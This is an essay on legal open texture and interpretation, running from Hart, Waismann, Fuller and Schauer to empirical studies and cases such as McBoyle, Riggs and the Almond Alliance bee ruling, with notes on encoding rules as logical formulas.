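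Bix connects the two ideas by imagining a very careful draughtsman who spends hours listing everything that might be in a park and might be a vehicle, with a clause for each. Any cases he still failed to foresee would be much more like Waismann's. But Bix reads Hart's main argument as one about policy rather than language. Hart admits that judges could reduce their discretion by fixing necessary and sufficient conditions, but he objects that this would have bad results. On Bix's reading, Hart is arguing that people should interpret rules in a way that leaves judges some discretion.

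Hart disagreed. In a 1991 letter to Bix, which Thornton quotes, he wrote that he had meant a feature of any language with general terms for classifying things, not only of statutes. Thornton does not think this settles the matter, because three years earlier Hart had spoken of the open-textured character of many legal *rules*. Thornton concludes that the two men were describing different phenomena, and that Hart's "open texture of law" is closer to what legal scholars usually call vagueness.

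Zeifert thinks the difference is one of degree. Some of Waismann's examples are ordinary too, such as "intelligent", since we cannot list everything a person must do to count as intelligent. Zeifert explains that Waismann usually needed stranger examples because he starts with an object and asks what to call it, and we can nearly always find some word for an object. Hart starts with a word in a rule and asks what it covers, so a small change in the object is enough to raise a doubt.

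Zeifert also argues that Hart anticipated prototype theory, which grew out of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s. Rosch found that people organise many categories around their best examples and judge other members by their similarity to these. In her studies, a car was a more typical vehicle than a skateboard, and skis and surfboards were borderline cases. Her findings closely resemble Hart's distinction between core and penumbra, and they are better evidence for it than his own intuitions about language. But Zeifert also uses the theory to correct Hart. A penguin is an atypical bird but still fully a bird, so a category can have better and worse examples without having an unclear boundary. On this evidence, Hart went too far in claiming that every rule has a penumbra, if a penumbra means vagueness.

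Thornton is right that the bicycle and the roller skates are cases of ordinary vagueness. The electric toy is closer to Waismann's idea, because Hart supposes that the council did not foresee it and perhaps could not have. Bix's reading and Hart's letter are also easier to reconcile than they seem, since Hart argues in chapter VII both that language makes some choices unavoidable and that, as a matter of policy, we should not suppress the rest. Hart's main addition to Waismann is the indeterminacy of aim, which does not arise in Waismann's puzzle about the cat because people only have to decide what to call it, not what they want from it.

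### Who may add an exception?

In his remark about rules that end in "unless …", Hart says that rules can have exceptions that nobody could list completely, which makes them defeasible. Thornton notes that Hart borrowed the word "defeasible" in 1949 from property law, where it describes an interest that certain events can terminate but that otherwise remains intact. Open texture may seem to make all legal rules defeasible, since any rule may have to be applied to a case that its authors did not foresee.

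In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) distinguishes two kinds of open texture. Law gets the first from the language it is written in, while Hart and others attribute the second to law itself. They hold that the second kind makes legal rules necessarily defeasible. Schauer disagrees, arguing that this second kind and defeasibility are both features of some rules in some legal systems, not part of the nature of law or of rules.

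An ambulance shows why the inference fails. It is plainly a vehicle, but few people would want to stop it from reaching a casualty in the park. Suppose one council authorises its wardens to make exceptions when the by-law would do serious harm. Another tells its wardens to enforce the by-law as written and report bad results, so that the council can amend it. The word "vehicle" means the same in both towns, and both councils failed to foresee the same emergency, but the by-law is defeasible only in the first town.

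Hart could reply that the stricter council is being foolish. That may be true, but it is a criticism of the council's choice, which concedes Schauer's point that there is a choice to make. Chapter VII partly supports Schauer, since Hart says there that legal systems differ in how far they acknowledge the need for fresh decisions. Some systems may have good reason to be strict, for instance if lawmakers do not trust officials to make exceptions fairly.

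For someone designing a machine to apply the by-law, the choice shows up in the formula. There are at least three candidates:

1. Vehicle(x) ∧ InPark(x) → Forbidden(x)
2. Vehicle(x) ∧ InPark(x) ∧ ¬Ambulance(x) → Forbidden(x)
3. Vehicle(x) ∧ InPark(x) ∧ ¬Excepted(x) → Forbidden(x)

The first formula allows no exceptions, and the second allows one that the council has listed. The third, which is the closest to Hart's "unless …", leaves Excepted(x) undefined, so someone has to say in each case whether it holds. The designer can't choose between them using logic or the meaning of "vehicle", so she has to find out who has the authority to make exceptions in this legal system. If the council gave that power to its wardens, she takes it away from them by building an automatic gate on the first formula. A program that fills in Excepted(x) in the third formula would have a power that the council refused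 to its own staff, if the council had kept that power for itself.

The toy car is a different problem, because even if a council forbids its wardens to make exceptions, someone must still decide whether the toy is a vehicle. All three formulas need a value for Vehicle(x), and choosing a default value is also a decision. If the gate opens for anything its database does not list as a vehicle, the toy car gets in, although nobody on the council weighed the children's pleasure against the quiet.

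## Was Fuller right that even clear cases depend on purpose?

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), his reply to Hart's lecture, Lon Fuller attacked Hart's account of the core. Hart had said that a car is plainly a vehicle, so the by-law plainly covers it. Fuller thought people find the car an easy case because they already know roughly what the by-law is for. If he was right, the predicate Vehicle(x) leaves out the purpose that makes even an ordinary car a clear case.

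### Fuller's account of an easy case

On Fuller's reading, Hart thinks that interpreting a rule usually means working out what a single word covers. The word has a standard instance that stays the same in every context, and a judge who applies the word to it does nothing creative. The judge considers the rule's purpose only in the penumbra.

Fuller objects that judges seldom interpret single words. They have to interpret a sentence, a paragraph or a whole page of a statute, and a paragraph has no standard instance that stays constant across contexts.

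He also thinks Hart is wrong about the cases that do seem to depend on the meaning of one word. Nobody who enforces the by-law worries about the difference between a Ford and a Cadillac, and Fuller explains this by the by-law's general aim. The council may have wanted to keep the park quiet or to protect people strolling there. A noisy car would defeat either aim, so a warden can turn it away "without thinking" about which one the council had in mind.

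By this test, a case is easy if the rule covers it on every plausible statement of the rule's purpose. The test explains how people can find a rule clear while disagreeing about what it is for. But it has trouble with an electric car driven along the path at walking pace. The car makes no noise and endangers hardly anyone, so neither of Fuller's two purposes clearly requires keeping it out, yet few drivers who saw the sign would think they could take it in. Fuller could add more purposes, such as keeping the paths clear. But if he adds purposes until the rule forbids the car, he is using the word "vehicle" to choose them.

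### The truck and the railway station

Fuller's best-known example is a truck used in the Second World War and still in perfect working order. Some local patriots want to mount it on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and other citizens, who think it an eyesore, cite the by-law banning vehicles from the park. Fuller asks whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra. Either answer is a problem for Hart. If the truck is in the core, the by-law bans a memorial that adds no traffic. If it is in the penumbra, a working truck is not a standard instance of a vehicle, and it is hard to see why a car would be.

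Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers Fuller's example of a truck bolted to a pedestal unfortunate. Someone could argue that a thing that cannot move is not a vehicle, so the by-law does not cover the truck and its words do not conflict with good sense. Schauer finds this argument weak, since people talk about "disabled vehicles", but it distracts from Fuller's point.

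Fuller's other example avoids the problem. A statute makes it a misdemeanour, punishable by a five-dollar fine, to sleep in any railway station. The police bring two men before a judge. The first is a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright, when an officer heard him gently snoring. The second had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but an officer arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the second man and frees the first has been unfaithful to the law. He plainly expects us to say no, and he suggests that "sleep" in this statute could mean something like spreading oneself out on a bench or floor as if for the night.

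Schauer prefers this example because sleep is a physiological state and the passenger was asleep. Courts have faced the same kind of conflict. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889), Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather and claimed his inheritance under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made exceptions for fraud, duress and incapacity, but none for murder. The majority refused to let him inherit, though it agreed with the dissent that the statute, read literally, gave him the property.

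### Replies on Hart's behalf

Hart could reply that the truck is a vehicle, the by-law covers it, and the result is bad. The council should then amend the by-law, or an official should make an exception if he has the authority. Likewise, the passenger did sleep in the station, but the judge may have good reason to let him off. This reply separates what a rule covers from what people should do about it, which was the point of Hart's lecture.

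Fuller's own example depends on this separation. Schauer imagines the patriots wanting to plant a bed of poppies instead. Nobody would have thought the by-law relevant, because poppies are not vehicles. The truck is a puzzle only because the word "vehicle" covers trucks before anyone asks about the rule's purpose.

Schauer also rejects the charge that Hart relied on single words. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Supreme Court held that a statute against wilfully obstructing the mail or its carriers did not apply to an officer who had arrested a mail carrier. The statute's meaning is fairly clear, though it does not come from any single word. Hart needs to claim only that sentences have some clear applications. Schauer argues that sentences must have a meaning that carries over from one occasion to another, because otherwise people could not understand sentences they had never met before.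 He says he understands more on first reading a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, a subject he knows nothing about, than a French provision on freedom of expression, a subject he knows much better.

Another reply is that purposes have penumbras too. If the council wanted a safe park, the memorial truck seems harmless, unless children climb on it. If the council wanted a pleasant park, the people who call the truck an eyesore may be right to object. Someone has to choose a statement of the purpose and then decide whether the truck defeats it, which is the same kind of classification problem as deciding whether a toy car is a vehicle.

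Fuller would answer that he meant, as Schauer explains, the purpose that a reasonable person could see a reasonable law as serving, not what the councillors had in mind. This helps a judge when the councillors never considered the question, but reasonable people can disagree about what a park is for.

Fuller's treatment of Nazi law raises a further difficulty. *Finding Wittgenstein at the Core of the Rule of Recognition* (Sebok, 1999) describes Fuller's theory that law has an "internal morality" of eight conditions, one of which is that officials may not ignore the rules they administer. Fuller used this theory to argue that certain Nazi laws were not law. In one case, a German woman denounced her husband to the authorities in 1944 for criticising Hitler. A 1938 law forbade people from "publicly" seeking to weaken the nation's will in wartime, but the husband had spoken to his wife in private.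 Fuller objected that officials had disregarded their own rule.

This objection is sound only if "publicly" limits what officials may do even when a wider reading would serve the regime's purpose of suppressing dissent. But fining the man with the blanket, who was awake, also extends a penal statute beyond its words. Fuller could distinguish the cases by saying that keeping benches free is a legitimate purpose and suppressing dissent is not. The husband would then be protected only if officials shared Fuller's view of which purposes are legitimate, so a literal reading of "publicly" would protect him better.

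In the preface to a 1983 collection of his essays, Hart conceded that a legal system could draw the line between core and penumbra by purpose or intention instead of ordinary language. Schauer thinks this narrows the dispute. Fuller considers reading rules by their purpose a necessary feature of anything that deserves to be called law, while Hart considers it a practice that a legal system may or may not adopt.

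Hart's position is stronger, because courts sometimes enforce the words of a statute even when the result looks like a mistake. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a statute required people to file a document "prior to December 31". The Supreme Court enforced those words, despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. The decision may be harsh, but it is hard to deny that the court was applying law. Schauer defends such results as a drawback we may have to accept to stop judges, officials and police officers from rewriting rules when they think, perhaps wrongly, that they can improve them.

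Fuller described an important part of legal practice, especially in the United States, where *Riggs* and *Kirby* are familiar precedents. But judges see only a small and unusual share of the situations in which people apply rules. Schauer gives the example of a driver who arrives in a pickup truck with his family and a picnic, sees the sign and turns around. Fuller showed that people can get an answer nobody should want from the words of a rule, but not that they must consult its purpose to get any answer at all.

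### No answer and the wrong answer

An encoded rule can therefore fail in two ways. With the toy car, nobody can say whether Vehicle(t) is true, so the formula gives no result until someone decides. With the passenger, Sleeps(p) is true and the formula gives a fine, but the fine does nothing to keep benches free for people waiting for trains. Schauer writes that in the second case "our language does not fail us but our law does". He suggests calling this legal open texture, but it is not open texture in Waismann's sense, because nobody doubts that the passenger was asleep.

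Better definitions help with the first failure. The railway could define sleep by a pattern of brain activity, which would settle whether a man with his eyes closed was asleep or only resting. But this definition would strengthen the case against the snoring passenger and still acquit the man with the blanket. In *Locke*, the condition compared two dates, which is about as precise as a legal predicate can be. The kind of formal system Heydari and Leowald recommend for deadlines would have certified that a document filed on 31 December was late, which was correct under the statute's wording.

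Fuller's reading of "sleep" gives the verdict he wants on both men, so a drafter might object that it is just a better definition. But as a definition, it covers a traveller who lies down on the floor because snow has stopped the trains, and leaves out someone who spends every night in the station sitting upright.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, explain why a rule's text keeps failing to match its purpose. Lawmakers usually forbid a type of action because it tends to cause some harm, but not every instance causes that harm, and other actions cause it too. Following Schauer, they call a rule overinclusive when its text covers an act that does not offend its purpose, and underinclusive when its text misses an act that does. Redrafting can correct the mismatches people have noticed, but it usually creates others.

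The failure in the passenger's case is also harder to detect. A well-designed program stops and asks for input when it has no value for Vehicle(t), but nothing makes it stop for the passenger, because the premises are true and the inference is valid. Someone has to compare the output with the rule's purpose to notice the error.

### Adding the purpose to the formula

An encoder might try to prevent the second failure by writing the purpose into the rule. Suppose DefeatsPurpose(x) means that x is using the station in the way the statute aims to prevent. There are then at least three candidate formulas:

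1. Sleeps(x) → Fined(x)
2. Sleeps(x) ∧ DefeatsPurpose(x) → Fined(x)
3. DefeatsPurpose(x) → Fined(x)

The table gives their results, on the assumption that a person goes free unless the formula makes him liable.

| Person in the station | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tramp asleep along a bench | fined | fined | fined |
| Passenger asleep upright | fined | free | free |
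| Man with a blanket, still awake | free | free | fined |
| Passenger awake with a newspaper | free | free | free |

Under the second formula, the rule's purpose can exempt a sleeper but cannot make anyone else liable, so the man with the blanket is not fined. Only the third matches Fuller's verdict on both men, and it no longer mentions sleep. Under it, a woman who fills a bench with her suitcases could also be fined, which is odd for a rule against sleeping. Fuller avoids this by keeping the word "sleep" and using the rule's purpose to determine what it means. In a formula, that would mean replacing Sleeps(x) with a predicate such as SettlesForTheNight(x), and someone would have to consult the purpose to decide who satisfies it.

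Whichever formula the encoder chooses, DefeatsPurpose(x) is an undefined predicate. To evaluate it, someone has to state the purpose, predict how the person's conduct will affect it, and decide how much harm defeats it. The statute may have conflicting purposes. If the people running a station want to keep benches free and also to shelter stranded travellers, they need to rank these aims before anyone can judge the case of the traveller in the snow.

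Researchers in AI and law have formalised parts of this reasoning. *Argumentation and explanation in the law* describes one approach that treats interpretation as a decision, in which the best reading is the one whose consequences most promote the relevant values. Another approach represents methods of interpretation as defeasible rules. One such rule is to give a provision the meaning a native speaker would give it, unless there is a reason to interpret it differently. Another is to apply the provision in a way compatible with its purpose. For the sleeping passenger, the first rule supports a fine and the second opposes it, so the program has to compare the reasons for each. This makes the conflict explicit, but people still have to supply the purpose and the grounds for preferring one reading.

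The alternative is to settle the interpretation before encoding the rule. *Legal linguistic templates and the tension between legal knowledge representation and reasoning* holds that a formalisation meant for legal reasoning needs a single interpretation for specific circumstances at a particular time. A lawyer considers the rule's purpose once, when choosing the predicates, and the program applies her choice. This works for the circumstances she considered, but if the patriots bring their truck ten years later, the program will apply a reading she chose without thinking about memorials.

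### What people do when text and purpose conflict

Hart and Fuller both relied on their own sense of how people apply rules. Struchiner and colleagues tested this in four studies with volunteers recruited through social media, some of whom had legal training.

In the first study, 272 people read about a restaurant owner who bans dogs after one disturbs his customers. They were given both the text of the rule and its purpose, and each judged four of eight cases. Ninety per cent said that a quiet dog hidden in a purse broke the rule, but only 27% said that a robot dog did, although participants rated the robot as much more of a nuisance. This suggests that they relied more on the text than on the purpose. But only 48% said that a guide dog broke the rule. Participants considered the guide dog and the quiet dog to be dogs to about the same degree, and thought that both bothered customers very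 little, so neither the text nor the stated purpose explains the gap. Perhaps many of them thought that a blind customer is entitled to bring her dog. If so, adding a purpose condition to the formula would not capture their reason.

The second study varied text and purpose separately. Two hundred people judged cases under four rules: no shoes in the house, no vehicles in the park, no sleeping at the station, and no mobile phones in class. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant would say someone had broken the rule.

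| | Offends the purpose | Does not offend the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Violates the text** | 93% | 62% |
| **Complies with the text** | 22% | 4% |

If people followed the text alone, the figures would be close to 100% across the top row and 0% across the bottom. If they followed purpose alone, the left column would be high and the right column low. The results are closer to the first pattern, but text alone does not explain them. Participants with legal training gave similar answers.

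The by-law was the one rule that did not fit. The study was about conflicts between text and purpose, and the researchers had used a toy car as the case that violated the by-law's text harmlessly. But it was unsettled whether the by-law's wording covered a toy car, and most participants did not think that it did.

How the researchers asked the question also affected the answers. In the third study, 175 people judged borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message under a law against texting while driving. Each participant answered only one type of question: whether the person had broken the rule, had done what its text describes, or deserved moral blame. Judgments that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with judgments of blame (0.61) as with judgments about the rule's text (0.55).

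The fourth study, with 364 people, returned to clear conflicts between text and purpose. Participants rated their agreement that someone had broken the rule on a scale from 1 to 7. When the researchers did not ask about blame, the average ratings were nearly the same for harmless violations of the text (3.46) and harmful acts that complied with it (3.54). When they did ask about blame, the averages were 4.58 and 3.45. People seem readier to say that a harmless act broke the rule if they can say separately that nobody deserves blame for it. Hart's defender draws the same distinction about the truck, but people do not always draw it unprompted.

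The results fit two explanations. The ordinary concept of a rule may include both text and purpose, or it may include only text, and people's reluctance to condemn a blameless person distorts their answers. De Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen (2023) favour a version of the first in *Rule is a dual character concept*. They start from the finding that when someone blamelessly violates a rule's text, about half of participants say the person violated the rule and the rest say they did not.

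The preference for text extends beyond one country. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, ran studies with 5,794 participants, including a survey experiment in 15 countries. They found a dominant tendency to follow the letter of a rule over its spirit, though the strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries. Legal experts showed it more strongly than laypeople, and Universiteit Leiden (2022) reports that this held even when the experts' literal reading conflicted with their moral view of the act.

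These surveys cannot show whether purpose is necessary to law, since a practice can be common without being necessary. In the studies on clear conflicts, the researchers also told participants what each rule was for, which made Fuller's method easier to use than it is in a real park. A participant who says someone broke a rule may also think nobody should punish the rule-breaker.

Hannikainen and colleagues also offer coordination as an explanation for the preference. They had pairs of participants play a game that rewarded them for giving matching interpretations without communicating, and this incentive kept the players closer to the literal meaning. Two people who disagree about what a park is for can still expect each other to call a truck a vehicle. Similarly, people who have to plan around an encoded rule need to predict its results, which is a reason to encode the rule's text even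 though it will sometimes defeat the rule's purpose. But this reason is weaker for the toy car, because people can coordinate on a literal meaning only if they agree on what it is.

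## Why do "vehicle", "person" and "reasonable" resist definition?

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* holds that rules about abstractions, such as justice or helpfulness, are much harder to specify than rules about concrete things such as vehicles. That is true, but legal words also differ in function. "Vehicle" classifies objects. "Person" gives a legal status to whatever it applies to, so people who argue about the word are usually arguing about who should have that status. Applying "reasonable" requires evaluating what somebody did. An encoder who only looks for better definitions will therefore choose the wrong remedy for "person" and "reasonable".

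### An aeroplane and a poultry shed

A federal court convicted William McBoyle of transporting a stolen aeroplane from Ottawa, Illinois, to Guymon, Oklahoma, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine. The National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919 made it a crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines. Congress had defined the term to cover cars, trucks, motorised wagons and motorcycles, together with every other self-propelled vehicle "not designed for running on rails". If we treat that list as complete, the definition becomes:

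MotorVehicle(x) ↔ Automobile(x) ∨ Truck(x) ∨ Wagon(x) ∨ MotorCycle(x) ∨ (SelfPropelled(x) ∧ Vehicle(x) ∧ ¬ForRails(x))

An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, so the case depended on whether it satisfied Vehicle(x), which the definition uses but does not define. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes conceded that "vehicle" can cover an aircraft. But he wrote that in everyday speech the word "calls up the picture of a thing moving on land", and the other items on the list all run on land. Aeroplanes were well known in 1919, yet nobody mentioned them in the congressional reports or debates.

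The case is not one of open texture in Waismann's sense, because aeroplanes were well known and Congress could have dealt with them but did not. It also shows why an encoder can't reuse one Vehicle(x) predicate across statutes. As Holmes noted, a 1922 tariff act used "vehicle" for conveyances on land and in the air, while a 1930 act expressly excluded aircraft.

Holmes's second argument does not depend on what "vehicle" means. He admitted that a thief is unlikely to consult the statute before stealing, but he thought the law should still give fair warning in language that ordinary people understand. He also thought judges should not extend a criminal statute by guessing what Congress would have written if it had thought of aeroplanes. For a program, this means treating a criminal statute's predicate as false by default when it is doubtful whether it holds.

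English judges did not follow that default in *Garner v Burr* (1951). A farmer had put iron wheels on a poultry shed and towed it along a public road behind his tractor. The prosecution charged him with using a vehicle without pneumatic tyres, but the magistrates acquitted him because they did not consider a poultry shed a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that dictionaries describe a vehicle mainly as a means of carrying people or goods, and that nobody had found that the shed was carrying anything. But he thought the legislation was aimed at anything on wheels pulled by a tractor or motor vehicle.

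The decision makes sense if the tyre rule is meant to protect the road, because iron wheels damage the surface whatever they carry. It fits Fuller's view that a rule's purpose shapes what its words cover. But the farmer faced a criminal penalty, so Holmes's argument about fair warning also applied, since few farmers would have thought of a hen house as a vehicle.

Commercial Motor's *Is a Threshing Machine a Wagon* reports an earlier dispute of this kind, over a threshing machine bolted to a wheeled frame. The machine could work without the frame, which was there only for moving it, but the two together counted as one movable vehicle.

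The Road Traffic Act 1960 defined a motor vehicle as "a mechanically propelled vehicle intended or adapted for use on roads". Commercial Motor's *Are Dumpers Motor Vehicles?* describes how this led to litigation over the dumpers that carry earth around building sites. Lawyers had to argue about what makes a vehicle "mechanically propelled" and "intended or adapted" for roads. In *Burns v Currell* (1963), a man had driven a go-kart on a public road. Lord Parker, Goddard's successor, said that it was by no means easy to define "intended or adapted" exactly. He held that to apply Parliament's definition, a court should ask whether a reasonable person looking at the vehicle would say that one of its uses was on the road, rather than what the driver had in mind at the time. The go-kart failed this test, so it was not a motor vehicle.

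### What people call a vehicle

Holmes relied on his own sense of everyday speech. American courts now often look for a word's ordinary meaning in dictionaries, and sometimes in corpora, large searchable collections of text. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) examined whether these sources match how people understand words, starting with "vehicle".

Tobia divided 206 people into three groups and asked each group about ten objects. The first group answered whether each object was a vehicle. The second worked from a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something". The third worked from usage data, which consisted of some example sentences and a list of words that often occur near "vehicle", such as "electric" and "motor". For the second and third groups, he replaced "vehicle" with the invented word "ailac" so that they could not easily rely on what they already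 knew. He then repeated the experiment with 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 laypeople, this time using 25 objects. Legal training made little difference to the answers.

Every judge whom Tobia asked directly said that a bus is a vehicle, but only 68% of the judges working from usage data agreed. For a horse-drawn carriage, his figures work out at 83% and 25%. The dictionary definition, by contrast, was too broad. Of the judges who applied it, 32.3% counted a pair of crutches as a vehicle and most counted a baby carrier worn on the shoulders, whereas only 8.3% of those asked directly counted the crutches. In all three populations, people split about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle.

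Judges still disagree about whether an aeroplane, like the one in McBoyle, is a vehicle. Tobia's error rates imply that between half and three-quarters of the judges he asked directly said it is, compared with only 19% of those who relied on usage data. This counts only somewhat against Holmes's claim about everyday speech, because Tobia asked about the word on its own, ninety years later, whereas Holmes was reading it at the end of a list of things that run on land.

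In a further experiment that helps explain the gap, Tobia asked people to rate how far each of the ten objects was a "prototypical" vehicle and how far it was "technically" a vehicle. The answers based on usage data correlated at 0.93 with the "prototypical" ratings, while the answers people gave when asked directly correlated at 0.99 with the "technically" ratings. Answers based on usage data therefore seem to reflect typical vehicles, such as cars, while direct answers include untypical ones as well. Tobia suggests that the right sense depends on the rule. "Any and all vehicles" favors the broad sense, which may include bicycles, while "cars, trucks, and other vehicles", the form used in the *McBoyle* statute, favors the narrow one.

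In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, supporters of corpus methods respond by asking whether a use of a word can be ordinary if it is possible but never appears in the data. They report that the data contain rare examples of "vehicle" for a bicycle but none for an aeroplane. Tobia calls it a fallacy to infer from such an absence that a use is not ordinary, and his results support him. People may seldom write "vehicle" for an aeroplane simply because they have the word "aeroplane".

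An encoder might skip both sources and define the predicate by a survey, so that Vehicle(x) is true if at least *k* per cent of people say that x is a vehicle. Any plausible *k* would include buses and exclude crutches. But 83% of people said that a carriage is a vehicle, so it would count if *k* were 75 but not if *k* were 90, and Tobia declines to choose among cutoffs. Setting *k* at 100 would be useless, since about 5% of his lay participants said that a vehicle is not a vehicle, presumably through carelessness. The survey would produce a definite list, but somebody would still have to choose *k*, and the respondents would not have considered what the list was for.

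The difficulty extends beyond vehicles. In a final experiment with 2,835 people, Tobia tested ten terms, including "weapon", "food" and "animal", and again found large differences between people's direct judgments and the conclusions they drew from dictionaries or usage data. Across his experiments, someone who relied only on a dictionary or only on usage data would usually be wrong in 20% to 35% of cases.

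### Bees as fish

A legislature can avoid ordinary meaning by stipulating another. California's Fish and Game Code defines "fish" so that it includes several other kinds of animal. Leaving out eggs and body parts, the definition is:

Fish(x) ↔ WildFish(x) ∨ Mollusc(x) ∨ Crustacean(x) ∨ Invertebrate(x) ∨ Amphibian(x)

A bumble bee is an invertebrate, so a program would derive Fish(b) in one step. Whether a bee counts as a fish matters because California's Endangered Species Act of 1984 protects fish but does not mention insects. When the state's Fish and Game Commission made four species of bumble bee candidates for protection, almond growers and other farming groups sued. They won at trial but lost in the California Court of Appeal in *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022).

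The judges needed 35 pages to reach the result that the formula gives immediately. They accepted that "fish" commonly refers to animals that live in water, but held that the legislature had made the word a term of art. They then had to interpret the legislature's definition, and admitted that its scope was ambiguous. When the legislature added "invertebrate" to the definition in 1969, officials who supported the change gave examples such as starfish, sea urchins and sponges. The growers argued that a word takes its meaning from the words around it, so "invertebrate" in a definition of "fish" should cover only invertebrates that live in water.

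The court relied mainly on the Trinity bristle snail, a land animal that the Commission had listed as rare in 1980, which it could do only by treating the snail as a fish. The 1984 Act expressly kept the snail's protection, so the court inferred that the legislature had accepted land animals under the definition. Because judges must read conservation laws generously, the court concluded that the bees qualified too.

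This history was mixed. The 1984 bill at first named invertebrates separately, but the Senate removed the reference, and a Senate committee wrote that the bill would exclude all invertebrates. The court concluded that the committee was mistaken and preferred the wildlife agencies' view that the law already covered invertebrates.

The stipulated definition therefore stopped anyone from winning simply by pointing out that a bee is not a fish. Lawyers could still dispute what "invertebrate" covers. They could also dispute whether the definition applies at all, because the code adopts its definitions "unless the provisions or the context otherwise requires". The court accordingly declined to say whether a bee is a fish in other chapters of the code. Anyone encoding the code as formal rules has to represent the "unless" clause as an exception whose conditions nobody has listed.

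California's Supreme Court refused to review the case. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye explained that the refusal neither endorsed nor rejected the ruling, and that the legislature could amend the statute. She added that courts sometimes reach such results when they look for what lawmakers meant. In 2015, for example, the United States Supreme Court held that a fish is not a "tangible object" under one federal statute.

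### Who counts as a person?

In *Whiteley v Chappell* (1868), a man had voted in a dead neighbour's name in an English parish election for guardians of the poor, who administered relief. The statute made it an offence to impersonate "any person entitled to vote". The court quashed his conviction because a dead man is not entitled to vote. The judges regretted the result but thought they could uphold the conviction only by straining the words.

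The ruling frustrated the statute's obvious purpose, which was to stop people from casting votes that were not theirs. Everyone knew who the neighbour had been and that he was dead. The court had to decide which legal capacities he still had, and he had lost the one the statute required. Asking "Is he still a person?" would have been too coarse, because the dead keep some legal effects, such as wills that can bind the living.

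The law treats corporations as persons even though they have no body or mind. They can own property, make contracts and sue. In the United States, the federal Dictionary Act defines "person" in acts of Congress to include corporations, unless the context indicates otherwise. Lawmakers gave corporations this status because it is useful for a business to own things and owe debts in its own name, not because they found that companies closely resemble human beings.

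Being a legal person does not bring every right with it. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the telephone company wanted to keep documents from the public under an exemption for "personal privacy" in the freedom of information law. It argued that the statute defined "person" to include corporations, so a corporation must have personal privacy. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because "personal" in ordinary use refers to human beings. An encoder who attached every right to a single predicate, Person(x), would have got this case wrong. It is safer to use separate predicates, such as CanOwn(x), CanSue(x) and CanVote(x). A company satisfies only the first two.

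Animal advocates have asked courts to extend one of these rights, habeas corpus, to animals. This procedure lets a prisoner, or someone acting for the prisoner, have a court examine whether the detention is lawful. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, sought it for Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo, citing evidence that elephants have complex mental and social lives. Happy had passed a test in which an animal uses a mirror to find a mark on its own head.

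In 2022, New York's highest court ruled against the group by five votes to two. The majority did not dispute that elephants are intelligent, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. It warned that extending the writ to animals would disrupt the keeping of pets, farm animals and research animals, and left any change to the legislature. In dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson pointed out that courts had once used the writ to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property. He thought the court should have asked whether Happy's detention was unjust, without first requiring her to qualify as a person.

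Colorado's Supreme Court reached the same result in January 2025, without dissent, for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. The state's habeas statute is available to a "person", and the court held that an elephant is not one, however sophisticated its mind. Colorado's general statutory definition of "person" lists individuals, corporations, trusts and several other bodies, and ends with "other legal entity". That phrase doesn't settle whether a new candidate qualifies, because an entity is a legal entity only if the law already recognises it as one.

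The two sides in the elephant cases could agree on every fact about an elephant's memory, friendships and distress and still disagree about whether it is entitled to habeas corpus. This makes "person" different from "vehicle". When people argue about whether a canoe is a vehicle, they compare it with cars and boats and ask what the rule is for. The elephants' advocates pointed to features that elephants share with humans, and the courts replied that shared features do not confer legal personhood. That reply is hard to refute as a description of the law, since corporations are legal persons without having those features. It does not show that denying elephants legal personhood is right, and whether they are persons in the moral sense is a separate question.

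Some legislatures have decided in advance what cannot be a legal person. Utah's Legal Personhood Amendments of 2024 forbid government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, plants and nonhuman animals, among other things. This gives an encoder a clear answer, but the legislature did not reach it by studying the properties of rivers or computer programs, and a later legislature could change it.

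### Reasonable

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule names the facts that count, as in "drive below 50 km/h", while a standard asks for an evaluation when someone applies it, as in "drive reasonably". The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that they differ in when the law gets its content. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule before people act, while courts work out the content of a standard afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, and a standard takes more work to follow and apply. On this account, a rule is worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often, as speeding does, and a standard is better when situations are rare or vary widely.

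Holmes tried to turn part of a standard into a rule. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), a train had killed a driver at a level crossing where he could not see far along the track. Holmes held that a driver who can't otherwise be sure no train is near must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, standing railway wagons had blocked a driver's view. Justice Benjamin Cardozo observed that getting out would have been useless, because a train could arrive while the driver was walking back to his truck. The court abandoned Holmes's requirement and let a jury decide whether the driver had been careful enough. Holmes's rule was easy to apply and had a sensible purpose, but it required a precaution that could make a crossing more dangerous.

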